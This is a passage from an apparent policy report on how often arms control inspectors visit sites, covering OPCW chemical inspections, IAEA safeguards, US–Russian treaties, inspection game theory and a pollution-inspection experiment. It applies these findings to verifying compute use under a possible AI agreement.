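Repeat visits help the secretariat to reach more states, but the OPCW reported in 2022 that "some States Parties" had complained about how often inspectors returned to certain sites. The 2019 adjustment was partly meant to make an early return less likely. The planned number of repeat visits fell from 34 in 2020 to 27 in 2021 and 16 in 2022. An operator may reasonably feel that a second visit is unfair while thousands of sites elsewhere have had none, but an operator who expects no second visit for decades has little to fear from inspectors after the first.

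### What the members disagree about

The members discuss these questions in the Industry Cluster, a set of informal consultations. Because the talks are informal, many national positions do not appear in public documents. Ambassador Mohamed Basri of Morocco reported to the Council on chemical industry issues in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026).

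The argument for targeting is that a pharmaceutical or pesticide plant with versatile equipment could make a weapon far more easily than a soap factory, so a visit there is more useful. The 2008 review conference and the Council endorsed this in general terms. The United States wanted to go further, and in April 2009 its delegation asked members to keep working toward agreement on fuller declarations for OCPFs (Scoop, *Statement to the Executive Council Organization*). These could have given the secretariat more information about a site than its production range and product group. The 2011 compromise improved the targeting without fuller declarations, and the secretariat still has to judge sites on fairly crude information.

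**Geography.** Equitable geographical distribution is one of the treaty's criteria, and there is also a practical argument for it. If inspectors rarely visited most states, governments there would lose the habit of receiving them, and the few states they did visit might see the system as aimed at them. The 2011 guidelines set a numerical target to address this concern. The performance assessments mention concern about the shrinking number of states inspected but do not say which governments are concerned.

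Equal treatment can apply to states or to sites, however. The original lottery treated states equally but sites very unequally. A lottery that gave every site the same chance would send most visits to a few countries, unless the yearly limits prevented it. The method in S/962 falls between the two. States in the Asian group and the group of Western European and other states had about 90% of the inspectable OCPFs and 83% of the visits planned for 2022. Chance also creates differences between similar countries. States with 105 to 160 sites were due to receive between two and nine visits that year.

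Better targeting would reduce the geographical spread of inspections. The secretariat could rank all uninspected sites worldwide instead of within each state, but this would remove many low-scoring sites from pool A and probably some small states from the plan altogether.

**Proposals by states.** S/962 leaves out the treaty's third criterion, proposals by states, and the OPCW says this is why the method remains interim. Proposals would let governments act on information that the secretariat doesn't have. A state could suggest a site that worried it without making the open accusation that a challenge inspection involves. But a government could also use proposals to burden a rival's industry or see its technology. Members would have to decide how much weight to give a proposal and whether the inspected state could learn who made it.

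### The argument over Schedule 2

A related dispute concerns how many visits each class of plant should get. The budget divides the year's inspections among the classes before any lottery, and the share going to Schedule 2 plants has grown.

| Class | Inspections budgeted for 2015 | Inspections made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 19 | 10 |
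| OCPF | 169 | 130 |
| All | 241 | 200 |

The share of visits to Schedule 2 plants rose from 17% to about 25%. Much of the increase came in 2025, when Schedule 2 visits rose from 42 to 49 and OCPF visits fell by seven. If the number of sites stayed at its 2024 level, the average interval between visits fell from 5.5 years to 4.7 at Schedule 2 plants and rose from 32 years to 34 at OCPFs. The shift therefore made a noticeable difference at Schedule 2 plants and hardly any at OCPFs, though it took more inspector-days.

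The treaty requires the secretariat to decide how often to visit each Schedule 2 plant by assessing the risk it poses. These plants are not included in the OCPF lottery. In 2026 the members and the secretariat were discussing how to assess that risk and how often inspectors should return.

India's ambassador, Tuhin, told the Executive Council that members should revise the risk method, the return intervals and the division of visits among classes only by consensus, which would let India block any change (*National Statement of India at the 111th Session*, 2026). He added that a revision must not dilute the existing inspection system, but did not say which changes India would oppose.

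NACWC counted 36 Schedule 2 facilities and 602 OCPFs in India in 2023. More emphasis on Schedule 2 could bring India more inspections in total, because the yearly limit on visits to each state covers its OCPFs but not its Schedule 2 plants. Tuhin did not make this argument, and India's support for restoring 241 inspections a year suggests that avoiding visits is not its main concern. A consensus rule would let India or any other member block a new method, and disagreement has already kept the interim OCPF lottery in use for more than a decade.

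## Inspection rates in nuclear agreements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits sites far more often than the OPCW does. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, a task the agency calls safeguards. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities at over 1,380 facilities and other locations, according to its annual report. That is about 2.3 activities per site, nearly 60 times the 0.04 inspections per chemical plant in the same year. The real gap is probably somewhat smaller, because the IAEA's total also includes checks of a facility's design, and inspectors may carry out more than one activity on a trip.

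IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. The average IAEA activity took less than five days, compared with 11 inspector-days for an OPCW industry visit, though the two bodies may count days differently.

The IAEA's yearly total has changed little. It was 3,011 in 2018, at 1,314 sites, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*, and nearly 3,000 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency has had more material to check over the same period, and it copes partly by using equipment that works between visits. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, which show whether anyone has opened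 a container. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents and sealed it, they can usually check the seal on later visits instead of measuring again.

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards voluntarily, and only at facilities that the IAEA selects from those they offer. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2026) puts the number of selected facilities in 2024 at ten. The IAEA's high average inspection rate therefore comes almost entirely from visits to other states, and is weak evidence that the United States or China would accept frequent visits to its data centers.

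### From bomb-making time to visit frequency

The IAEA bases how often it inspects on an estimate of how fast a state could build a bomb. It begins with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It then estimates the conversion time, the time the state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a weapon. The agency uses the conversion time to set a timeliness goal, the longest time that should pass before it detects the diversion of one significant quantity.

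| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal | Visits a year to meet the goal by visits alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days as metal; 1 to 3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month | 12 |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months | 4 |
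| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year | 1 |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched if at least 20% of it is uranium-235.

This method works because a diversion leaves a lasting gap in the stock, so inspectors do not have to arrive while someone is removing the plutonium. If they measure the stock every month, accurately enough to detect the loss of 8 kg, they will find the gap within a month. The same method would also detect missing chips, but not a threshold run, which removes nothing from the building.

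Even for nuclear material, the goals are a compromise between early detection and the number of inspections. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have weapon parts ready about three weeks before the next one. Weekly inspections would eliminate most of that delay, but the agency would need to carry out more than four times as many.

The standard safeguards agreement also limits routine inspections. The maximum for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, it is 30√*E* inspector-days or 450, whichever is larger. *E* is the kilograms of plutonium the plant holds or the kilograms it processes in a year, whichever is larger. A plant with 400 kg can receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and a plant with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. The limit grows more slowly than the amount of plutonium but has no fixed ceiling, unlike the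 limit for Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, which is 20 visits a year in any one state.

A timeliness goal is of little use if inspectors lack access. In July 2025, after military attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities, the agency sent Iran a letter reminding it of the one-month goal for highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026, a military conflict stopped all of the agency's field verification in Iran. By early June, the only declared facility inspectors had returned to was the Bushehr power plant, for one routine inspection (IAEA, 2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that month, more than ten months after the letter, that the agency still could not verify the highly enriched uranium Iran had declared.

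### Random visits at short notice

The IAEA makes some of its visits at random times and with little warning, because an operator can plan around fixed dates. It calls these visits short-notice random inspections.

Suppose a violation leaves traces for 30 days and inspectors visit four times a year. If the visits are on known dates three months apart, the operator can time the violation so that the traces are gone before the next visit. If each visit is on an independently chosen random day, the chance that at least one occurs while the traces remain is about 29%. But random visits leave uneven gaps, and the chance of no visit in any given three months is about 32%. Fixed visits are better for finding evidence that lasts, such as missing plutonium, and random ones for evidence that the operator can remove. The IAEA can combine them by keeping a yearly stock-taking on a known date and adding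 random visits in between.

At some plants that make reactor fuel, the International Atomic Energy Agency has the operator regularly enter receipts and shipments in a log that cannot be changed afterward. Inspectors visit at random and compare the latest entries with the material on site. Because the operator makes every entry without knowing whether anyone will check it, a few visits provide evidence about the whole year. Data center operators could record their computer use in the same kind of log.

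An additional protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors access to more places and information in the states that adopt it. Inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, or in some cases on two hours' notice, while the OPCW has to give an ordinary chemical plant five days' notice. But the IAEA used this short-notice access only 183 times in 2018, for about 6% of its activities, so most of its work was still visits to sites that expect regular inspection.

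### Planning by state

The IAEA used to apply much the same inspection criteria to every facility of a given type. It now plans inspections for each state as a whole. Analysts map the ways the state could obtain material for a weapon, including through undeclared plants, and estimate how long each would take. The agency then concentrates on the most important steps.

The IAEA can make considerably fewer visits to a state if it is confident that the state has no hidden reprocessing plant. A state needs such a plant to extract plutonium from irradiated fuel before it can make a weapon. Without one, a missing fuel rod is less urgent, and the agency can accept a timeliness goal longer than three months. The agency needs an additional protocol to reach that level of confidence. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, a finding it calls the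 broader conclusion. Its evaluation of another 61 states with a protocol was still under way, according to the IAEA's summary of its safeguards statement.

The main objection to planning inspections state by state is that two states with identical reactors may receive different numbers of visits. Russia raised this objection from 2012 onward, arguing that judgments about individual states could let politics, or intelligence from rival governments, influence a technical process. The IAEA replied that it plans this way for every state with a safeguards agreement and that differences in treatment follow from objective factors. These include the size of the state's nuclear industry, the type of agreement it has signed and the agency's experience there. The agency also said the approach gives it no new legal rights.

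That reply is convincing for a factor such as whether a state has an enrichment plant, but less so for the state's cooperation with the agency, another listed factor, which takes more judgment to assess. Outsiders cannot check how the agency applies the factors, because it keeps its plans for individual states confidential. The OPCW publishes its selection formula, which lets members see how it treats them but gives a violator the same information. Member states have broadly accepted the IAEA's position. Their General Conference welcomed the agency's clarifications in 2024, according to a later IAEA report, and the European Union supported the approach in June 2026 while asking for more information.

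The IAEA's experience with states that hold very little nuclear material suggests that exemptions are risky. Since 1974 it has offered these states a simplified arrangement, the small quantities protocol. In 2005 its board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. Fifteen states still had the old version in 2024, and the IAEA could not draw any conclusion about them. An AI agreement that exempted states with few accelerators would require fewer visits, but inspectors might have no good way to notice when such a state acquired more.

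### Quotas between Washington and Moscow

American and Soviet negotiators set inspection rates by bargaining over quotas. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The quotas fell because most of the work came early, while the two sides were destroying their missiles.

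Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty Americans lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Soviet plant needed close attention because it still made a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, and a banned missile could have left on any day.

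Thirty inspectors working every day of the year would amount to almost 11,000 inspector-days, nearly five times what the OPCW used on the world's chemical industry in 2024. Very few sites could justify that. The arrangement also depended on each government accepting foreign inspectors at one of its own factories in return for the same right abroad.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, had no resident inspectors. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to bases with deployed weapons and eight to places such as storage and repair sites. With about 35 Russian sites open to inspection, American inspectors could visit the average site about once every two years. Inspectors named the base they would visit only after arriving in the country, and the host then had to restrict the movement of missiles there. On a missile base, the inspectors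 chose one missile and counted its warheads.

One visit every two years was tolerable because the visits were only one of several checks. The two governments exchanged data on their forces twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved. Each could also watch the other's silos and submarine ports by satellite. Building and deploying a militarily significant number of missiles would have taken years, so inspectors would have had several chances to notice the buildup.

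Inspection visits under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia refused inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 after fifteen years in force, and inspectors had traveled only in the first nine.

### What the treaty texts have in common

Andersson Sundén and his coauthors looked for patterns across a larger set of agreements, using a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is a provision for checking compliance, so one treaty can have several. The study came out of a two-day research sprint in April 2026, where about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with datasets from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

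Andersson Sundén and colleagues classified the mechanisms by who carries out the inspections. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of cases. International institutions provide the inspectors in 4.9% of bilateral cases and 47.4% of multilateral ones. Their explanation is that two governments can arrange mutual visits but a hundred would find it very hard, and that a state can less easily dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

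The study also found that international bodies use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Examples are the IAEA's cameras and seals, and the 337 facilities of the network that monitors for nuclear tests. A permanent institution can maintain equipment for decades and split the cost among many members. Bilateral treaties rely more on each side's own satellites and sensors. All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such surveillance are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment.

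If every mechanism is either bilateral or multilateral, the only counts that fit the percentages are 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The finding that institutions inspect ten times as often under multilateral treaties would then depend on three bilateral cases. With two more such cases, the ratio would fall to about six. The size of the difference would therefore be uncertain, though institutional inspection would almost certainly still be more common under multilateral treaties.

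Two days is enough to count the entries in a prepared database, and these counts are a fair guide to what negotiators have been willing to sign. They do not show which arrangements caught violations or how many visits took place. Mechanisms from the same treaty are not independent evidence, and many of the bilateral ones come from a single pair of rivals. International bodies may often use remote monitoring because of what they watch, such as stored nuclear material, rather than because of who employs the inspectors. The data are compatible with Andersson Sundén and colleagues' recommendation to monitor AI computing continuously, with on-site visits as a backstop, but do not test it.

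### Why the rates differ so much

| What inspectors visit | Sites | Visits a year | Visits per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile factory gate under the INF Treaty | 1 on each side | Permanent presence | Continuous |
| Nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards, 2024 | 1,380 | 3,150 | 2.3 |
| Russian sites under New START | About 35 | Up to 18 | Up to 0.5 |
| Schedule 2 chemical plants, 2024 | 229 | 42 | 0.18 |
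| OCPFs, 2024 | 4,441 | 137 | 0.03 |

Frequent visits are easier when there are few sites. To visit every OCPF at the IAEA's rate of 2.3 times a year, the OPCW would need roughly 85,000 inspector-days, nearly 40 times what it used for all industry inspections in 2024. But the number of sites cannot fully explain inspection rates, since the IAEA covers far more sites than New START did and visits them more often.

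Much of that difference comes from how quickly a violation could happen. A state could turn diverted plutonium into weapon parts within weeks, whereas a missile build-up large enough to upset the balance would take years and be visible from space. Governments pay for monthly checks on a few kilograms of plutonium partly because one significant quantity may be enough for a bomb that could destroy a city.

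Plants that could violate an agreement quickly are not always inspected often. Some OCPFs could probably switch to prohibited production within weeks, yet on average each is inspected once every 32 years. Governments evidently consider a violation at any particular plant unlikely, and there are too many plants to visit them all often. The comparison cannot show how much each of these conditions affects inspection frequency, because it covers only five cases and several conditions change at once.

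## What game theory says about random inspections

Budgets, treaty quotas and estimates of how fast a state could build a bomb have determined how often inspectors visit under existing agreements. Researchers can also approach the question from the violator's side with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. They can use it to work out how likely detection must be before a violation stops being worthwhile, and how an inspectorate should use its visits when an operator plans around them.

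### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a violator gains *g* if undetected and loses *b* if caught, while compliance has a payoff of zero. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected payoff from a violation is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pb*. Compliance is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *b*). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state that has signed an arms control treaty.

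The detection probability needed for deterrence depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the gain. It is 50% if the two are equal and 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain.

To allow for visits that miss the violation, the table divides the required detection probability by the chance that a visit finds it.

| Chance that a visit finds the violation | Chance of a visit needed if *b* = *g* | Chance of a visit needed if *b* = 9*g* |
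|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 25% | Deterrence impossible | 40% |

The average "other chemical production facility" (OCPF) had a 3.1% chance of being inspected in 2024. Even if inspectors recognized every violation, that chance would deter an operator only if the penalty were more than 31 times the gain from cheating. If they recognized half, the penalty would have to be about 64 times the gain. Penalties that large are possible for chemical weapons, where exposure could ruin a company or isolate a government, but nobody has measured the actual ratio.

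### Spreading a few visits over a year

An inspectorate usually has a limited number of visits and must decide when to use them. Dresher (1962) analyzed this problem for RAND, an American research organization, in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspectors Dresher had in mind could examine only some of the weapons from an assembly line, or only some of the earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call Dresher's model the earliest known inspection game over time.

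The game lasts *n* periods, and the inspector has *m* visits. In each period, the inspector decides whether to visit and the operator simultaneously decides whether to violate. The operator can violate only once. It sees every visit, so it knows how many are left. A violation is always caught if the inspector visits in that period, and never otherwise. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The operator's score is the opposite, so it loses as much from being caught as it gains from an undetected violation.

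Let V(*n*, *m*) be the inspector's expected score when both sides play as well as they can. With no visits left, the operator violates safely and V is −1. With a visit for every remaining period, the operator complies and V is 0. In between, the first period can end in four ways:

| | Operator complies | Operator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | V(*n*−1, *m*−1) | +1 |
| Inspector does not visit | V(*n*−1, *m*) | −1 |

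The inspector should visit with a probability *p* that makes both of the operator's choices equally good:

*p* V(*n*−1, *m*−1) + (1 − *p*) V(*n*−1, *m*) = *p* − (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* and substituting it back gives a rule for working out each game from shorter ones:

V(*n*, *m*) = [V(*n*−1, *m*) + V(*n*−1, *m*−1)] / [2 + V(*n*−1, *m*) − V(*n*−1, *m*−1)]

With one visit, for example, V is −1/3 for two periods and −1/2 for three. Dresher proved the general solution, in which C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*:

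V(*n*, *m*) = −C(*n*−1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

For one visit in 12 months, this gives −11/(1 + 12) = −11/13, or about −0.85. For three visits, it gives −165/(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) = −165/299, or about −0.55. The operator can therefore expect 85% of the gain from an undetected violation with one visit a year, and 55% with three.

With one visit, the inspector's best plan is to give each month from January to November a 1/13 chance and December a 2/13 chance. An operator who violates in January has an expected payoff of 12/13 − 1/13 = 11/13. An operator who waits until December and violates only if the visit has already happened has an 11/13 chance of violating safely, so waiting has the same expected payoff. If every month had the same chance, waiting would be better for the operator.

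A predictable schedule does much worse than a random one, because the operator can violate between visits and keep the whole gain. Subtler patterns have the same weakness. For example, if inspectors never visit a site two months in a row, its operator knows that no inspection will come in the month after a visit.

In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks in Munich, the fines should just cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of that cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that the checks were not purely random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors in time.

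In Dresher's game, a fixed quota of visits lets the operator expect some gain from a violation whenever there are fewer visits than periods, because the inspector may use up the visits early. A heavier penalty reduces this expected gain but cannot eliminate it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends the solution to other penalties. If the penalty is nine times the gain from an undetected violation, the operator can still expect 52% (11/21) of that gain with one visit a year and 7% (165/2515) with three.

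As a possible extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set a frequency of inspection instead of a number of visits, using a public random draw. For example, a site could have a 25% chance of a visit every month, regardless of earlier visits. It would average three visits a year, and a month-long violation would always face a 25% risk of inspection, which deters if the penalty is more than three times the gain. The drawback is an uncertain budget, though the uncertainty is small for a large system. With 100 such sites, the yearly total would usually be between 270 and 330 visits.

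The CWC's limit of two visits per plant per year creates the safe period that this method would avoid, because after the second visit managers know that no more will come that year. The OPCW's planned pause in December 2026 would also create a safe period, because plant managers could read about it in the news.

Von Stengel also allows for an operator who violates repeatedly. The inspector's best plan stays the same, provided that the penalty for each attempt is proportional to what the operator would have gained from it. Inspectors can therefore follow the plan without knowing how many violations they have missed. But repeated violations do more damage. With three visits in 12 months and a penalty equal to the gain, an operator who violates as often as possible can expect about 1.7 times the gain from a single success, compared with 0.55 times for an operator who violates only once.

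### When a fixed date works

The case for random visits in Dresher's game depends on the evidence disappearing at the end of the period. Avenhaus also considers violations that leave lasting evidence. In this model, a thorough inspection at the end of the year finds any violation, and the inspectorate can make one earlier visit. The operator gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, and *g* is now the gain from a violation that lasts the whole year.

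Without the earlier visit, deterrence requires a penalty larger than *g*. Suppose the earlier visit detects every violation already under way and never raises a false alarm. If its date is fixed at the middle of the year, no violation can go undetected for more than six months, so a penalty of half of *g* is enough. A random date would be no better, since the operator could wait for the visit and start a violation right after it.

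Random timing does help if the operator can't tell when the check takes place, because the penalty then needs to be only about 37% of *g*. Avenhaus and Krieger associate such unobservable checks with instruments and remote surveillance. In a data center, the inspectorate could read meters or logs remotely at times the operator doesn't know.

An AI agreement would need fixed inspection dates for counting chips and random ones for finding threshold runs. Avenhaus and Krieger also distinguish models in which earlier detection is always better from those in which inspectors must detect the violation within a critical time. A threshold run probably belongs to the second group, because inspectors who arrive after training has finished are too late to prevent the model from being created.

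### Why announce the plan

In Dresher's model, catching a violator is a good outcome for the inspector. A real inspectorate would prefer compliance, because even a detected violation means that the agreement has failed to prevent one. But if the two sides simply try to outguess each other, operators violate some of the time in equilibrium. If they always complied, the inspectorate would have no reason to spend money on visits, and once it stopped visiting, operators would have a reason to violate.

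Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, bases a solution on the inspector's ability to announce a randomized plan in advance. The operator lacks this advantage because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break that promise. The announcement gives the probability of a visit but not the dates, which are drawn at random.

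Von Stengel shows that the inspectorate should announce the same inspection probabilities it would use without an announcement, and that the operator then complies as long as any visits remain. Suppose the operator's penalty for a caught violation equals its gain from a missed one, and a caught violation harms the inspectorate half as much as a missed one. With three visits in 12 months, announcing the probabilities cuts the inspectorate's expected loss from 0.87 to 0.55, where a missed violation counts as 1. The remaining loss comes entirely from the 55% chance that the third visit happens before the last month, leaving the operator free to violate afterward.

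In theory, this plan leaves the operator indifferent between complying and violating. The inspectorate can make compliance the better choice by making visits slightly more likely than the formula requires.

An inspectorate may find it harder to keep to its plan than to announce it. After years without a violation, member states may want to save money by cutting visits, even though the visits may be the reason there were no violations. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether each visit takes place, with a probability others can check. The OPCW's published lottery, which combines targeting and chance, comes fairly close. Avenhaus and Okada (1992) write in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that several international safeguards systems notify states of their procedures in this way. By this reasoning, the IAEA may lose some deterrence by keeping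 its plans for individual states confidential, although publishing them could reveal what its analysts suspect.

### False alarms

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including both announced plans and imperfect evidence. It treats an inspection as a statistical test whose subject may be trying to mislead the tester. Such a test can miss a violation or raise a false alarm. In a data center, for example, inspectors might mistake a large inference job for training because of its power use.

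False alarms make compliance less attractive. If a compliant operator faces a false alarm with probability *α* and loses *f* from it, Avenhaus's condition for deterrence becomes *p* > (*g* + *fα*)/(*g* + *b*). If the penalty *b* is nine times the gain *g*, the loss *f* is three times the gain and the false-alarm rate *α* is 10%, false alarms raise the required detection probability *p* from 10% to 13%.

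False alarms also hurt the inspectorate, which gives it a reason to skip inspections when it expects compliance. Suppose it loses 10 points for a missed violation, 5 for a caught violation and 1 for a false alarm. Suppose also that an inspection detects a violation half the time and has the same 10% false-alarm rate. If the inspectorate doesn't announce its plan, the operator in Avenhaus's model violates about 4% of the time.

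The inspectorate can prevent this by announcing that it will always inspect and that it will raise an alarm only if the evidence reaches a stated threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but causes more false alarms. The best threshold causes the fewest false alarms while still leaving the operator no better off violating than complying.

Avenhaus and Okada extend the analysis to evidence that arrives in stages. If early detection has no special value, the inspectorate can wait until it has all the evidence, because more evidence improves its decision. Waiting would suit a yearly chip count but could be a serious mistake during a threshold run.

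### Several sites of unequal value

In a security game, a defender has too few guards or inspectors to cover every target. An attacker learns the probability that each target is covered and then chooses which one to attack. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. *AI for Social Impact*, a 2020 review, defines the solution as the randomized plan that is best for the defender when the attacker makes the best response to it.

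Suppose an inspectorate can visit only one of three data centers. An undetected violation would gain the violator 10 at site A, 6 at site B and 4 at site C. A visit always finds the violation, and the penalty is 2 at every site. The inspectorate wants to make the violator's best option worth as little as possible.

| Plan | Chance of visiting A | Chance of visiting B | Chance of visiting C | Violator's best expected gain |
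|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always visit the largest site | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6, at B |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6, at A |
| Chances in proportion to value | 50% | 30% | 20% | 4, at A |
| Best plan | 56% | 33% | 11% | 3.3, at any site |

The best plan makes all three sites equally attractive to the violator. If *v* is a site's value and *u* is the violator's expected gain, the site's chance of a visit must be (*v* − *u*)/(*v* + 2). The three chances add up to 100% when *u* is 10/3. Always visiting the largest site is no better than giving all three sites equal chances, because the violator moves to site B.

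An inspectorate can safely never visit a small site if violating there is worth less to the violator than risking inspection at a larger one. If site C were worth only 2, the best plan would be to visit A with a 60% chance and B with a 40% chance. The violator could then expect 2.8 at A or B and would have no reason to choose C. But if C's operator added enough chips to raise its value to 4, the inspectorate would have to start visiting it, so the plan depends on accurate information about each site.

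The best plan for one visit reduces the violator's gain but doesn't deter the violation. To deter it at all three sites, the inspectorate would have to visit them with probabilities of 83%, 75% and 67%, an average of 2.25 visits. With a penalty of about 13, one visit would be enough.

The inspectorate must also decide whether to send one large team or several small ones. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* gives a rule for two inspected parties, under which the team should be split only if a half-size team would find more than half as many violations as a full team. Suppose a half-size team finds 10% of violations and a full team 40%. Sending the full team to one party chosen at random gives each a 20% detection probability, twice what two half-size teams would achieve. If a half-size team found 30%, splitting the team to visit both parties would be better.

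According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a game-theoretic model to schedule marshals since 2009, and the US Coast Guard has used another to randomize patrols in ports such as Boston and New York. These uses show that the method is practical, but they are weak evidence that it prevents attacks, because evaluations of the deployed systems have been limited. In experiments, defenders did better when their models allowed for attackers who do not calculate perfectly, whether novices or security experts played the attackers.

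### Where the assumptions are weakest

Dresher assumes that inspectors always detect a violation if they visit while it is under way. This is unrealistic but fairly easy to correct, since later models allow for missed violations. An inspectorate could estimate how often its teams miss violations by staging test violations at cooperative sites.

Inspection games usually treat the violator as a single rational decision-maker, but a government does not always act as one, and a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Von Stengel lists games with several inspected parties as future work. A company may also respond to inspections differently than a calculation of risk and gain predicts, and field experiments can test this better than theory can.

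The detection probability needed to deter cheating is sensitive to errors in the estimated gain from cheating. If the inspectorate believes the penalty is nine times the gain, it will aim for a 10% detection probability. If the gain is actually three times its estimate, it needs 25%. For a great power that expects a lasting military lead from a threshold run, the gain could be far larger than any outsider's estimate.

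Deterrence through random inspections assumes that a penalty follows detection, which is probably the weakest assumption between great powers. The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council sanctions against themselves. If detection leads to punishment only some of the time, and the violator otherwise keeps the gain, the inspectorate must divide the required detection probability by the chance of punishment. With a penalty nine times the gain and a 50% chance of punishment, the required probability rises from 10% to 20%. If the chance of punishment is below 10%, even certain detection does not deter a violation.

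The most credible penalty may be that the other side stops complying too, since it would have its own reasons to do so. That could be a heavy loss for a state that wants its rival to keep complying, but it would deter much less if the violator expected to finish a decisive model before the rival could catch up. Political will can also change quickly. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, contrasts it with verification technology, where solutions last.

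Some arms control officials and political scientists object to this approach because it assumes that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by violating the treaty. This is a good answer, since the calculation does not accuse any particular state, but his reply does not make the estimates of gain and penalty more accurate.

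Avenhaus and Krieger argue that inspectors can plan visits without knowing what a government wants if the aim is to detect a violation as early as possible, because the best timing then depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. They acknowledge that deterrence still depends on political payoffs, and that serious applications of game theory are still rare.

Even when the aim is deterrence, an inspectorate may not need precise estimates to time its visits. In Avenhaus's model with one earlier visit and lasting evidence, a penalty of 60% of the gain from a full year's violation deters violations if the visit falls on any fixed date between late May and early August. A mid-year date works for every penalty above 50% of that gain, so the inspectorate can choose it without knowing the exact figure. It would still need to estimate the penalty and the gain to decide whether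 one earlier visit is enough.

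## Field experiments on inspecting more often or choosing targets better

Game theory can predict how a calculating operator would respond to more inspections, but finding out what real operators do takes an experiment. No arms control body has ever varied its inspection rate at random, though domestic regulators have done so for pollution, workplace injuries and income tax. Randomization matters because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, so inspected sites tend to look worse than uninspected ones even if the inspections help. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the inspections.

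### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat pollute heavily despite strict limits. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with the state's pollution regulator that doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants. Almost half of the 960 were textile plants. According to a summary of the same name by the research network J-PAL, each plant in the chosen half was certain to be inspected once in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another inspection in each later quarter. This averages about three visits a year, and an inspection in one quarter did not lower a plant's chance of another in the next. Von Stengel proposed much the same design for treaties.

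The regulator's recently retired staff made the extra visits. According to preliminary figures from 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, inspections rose from about two to four per plant per year, and the inspectors cited the treated plants for more violations.

The extra inspections hardly changed pollution. In a supplement to their article, Duflo and colleagues report that about 60% of pollution readings at comparison plants were within the legal limit at the end of the experiment. In one analysis, the extra inspections raised that share by 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.4, so the true effect could easily be zero. In another, the gain was only weakly significant.

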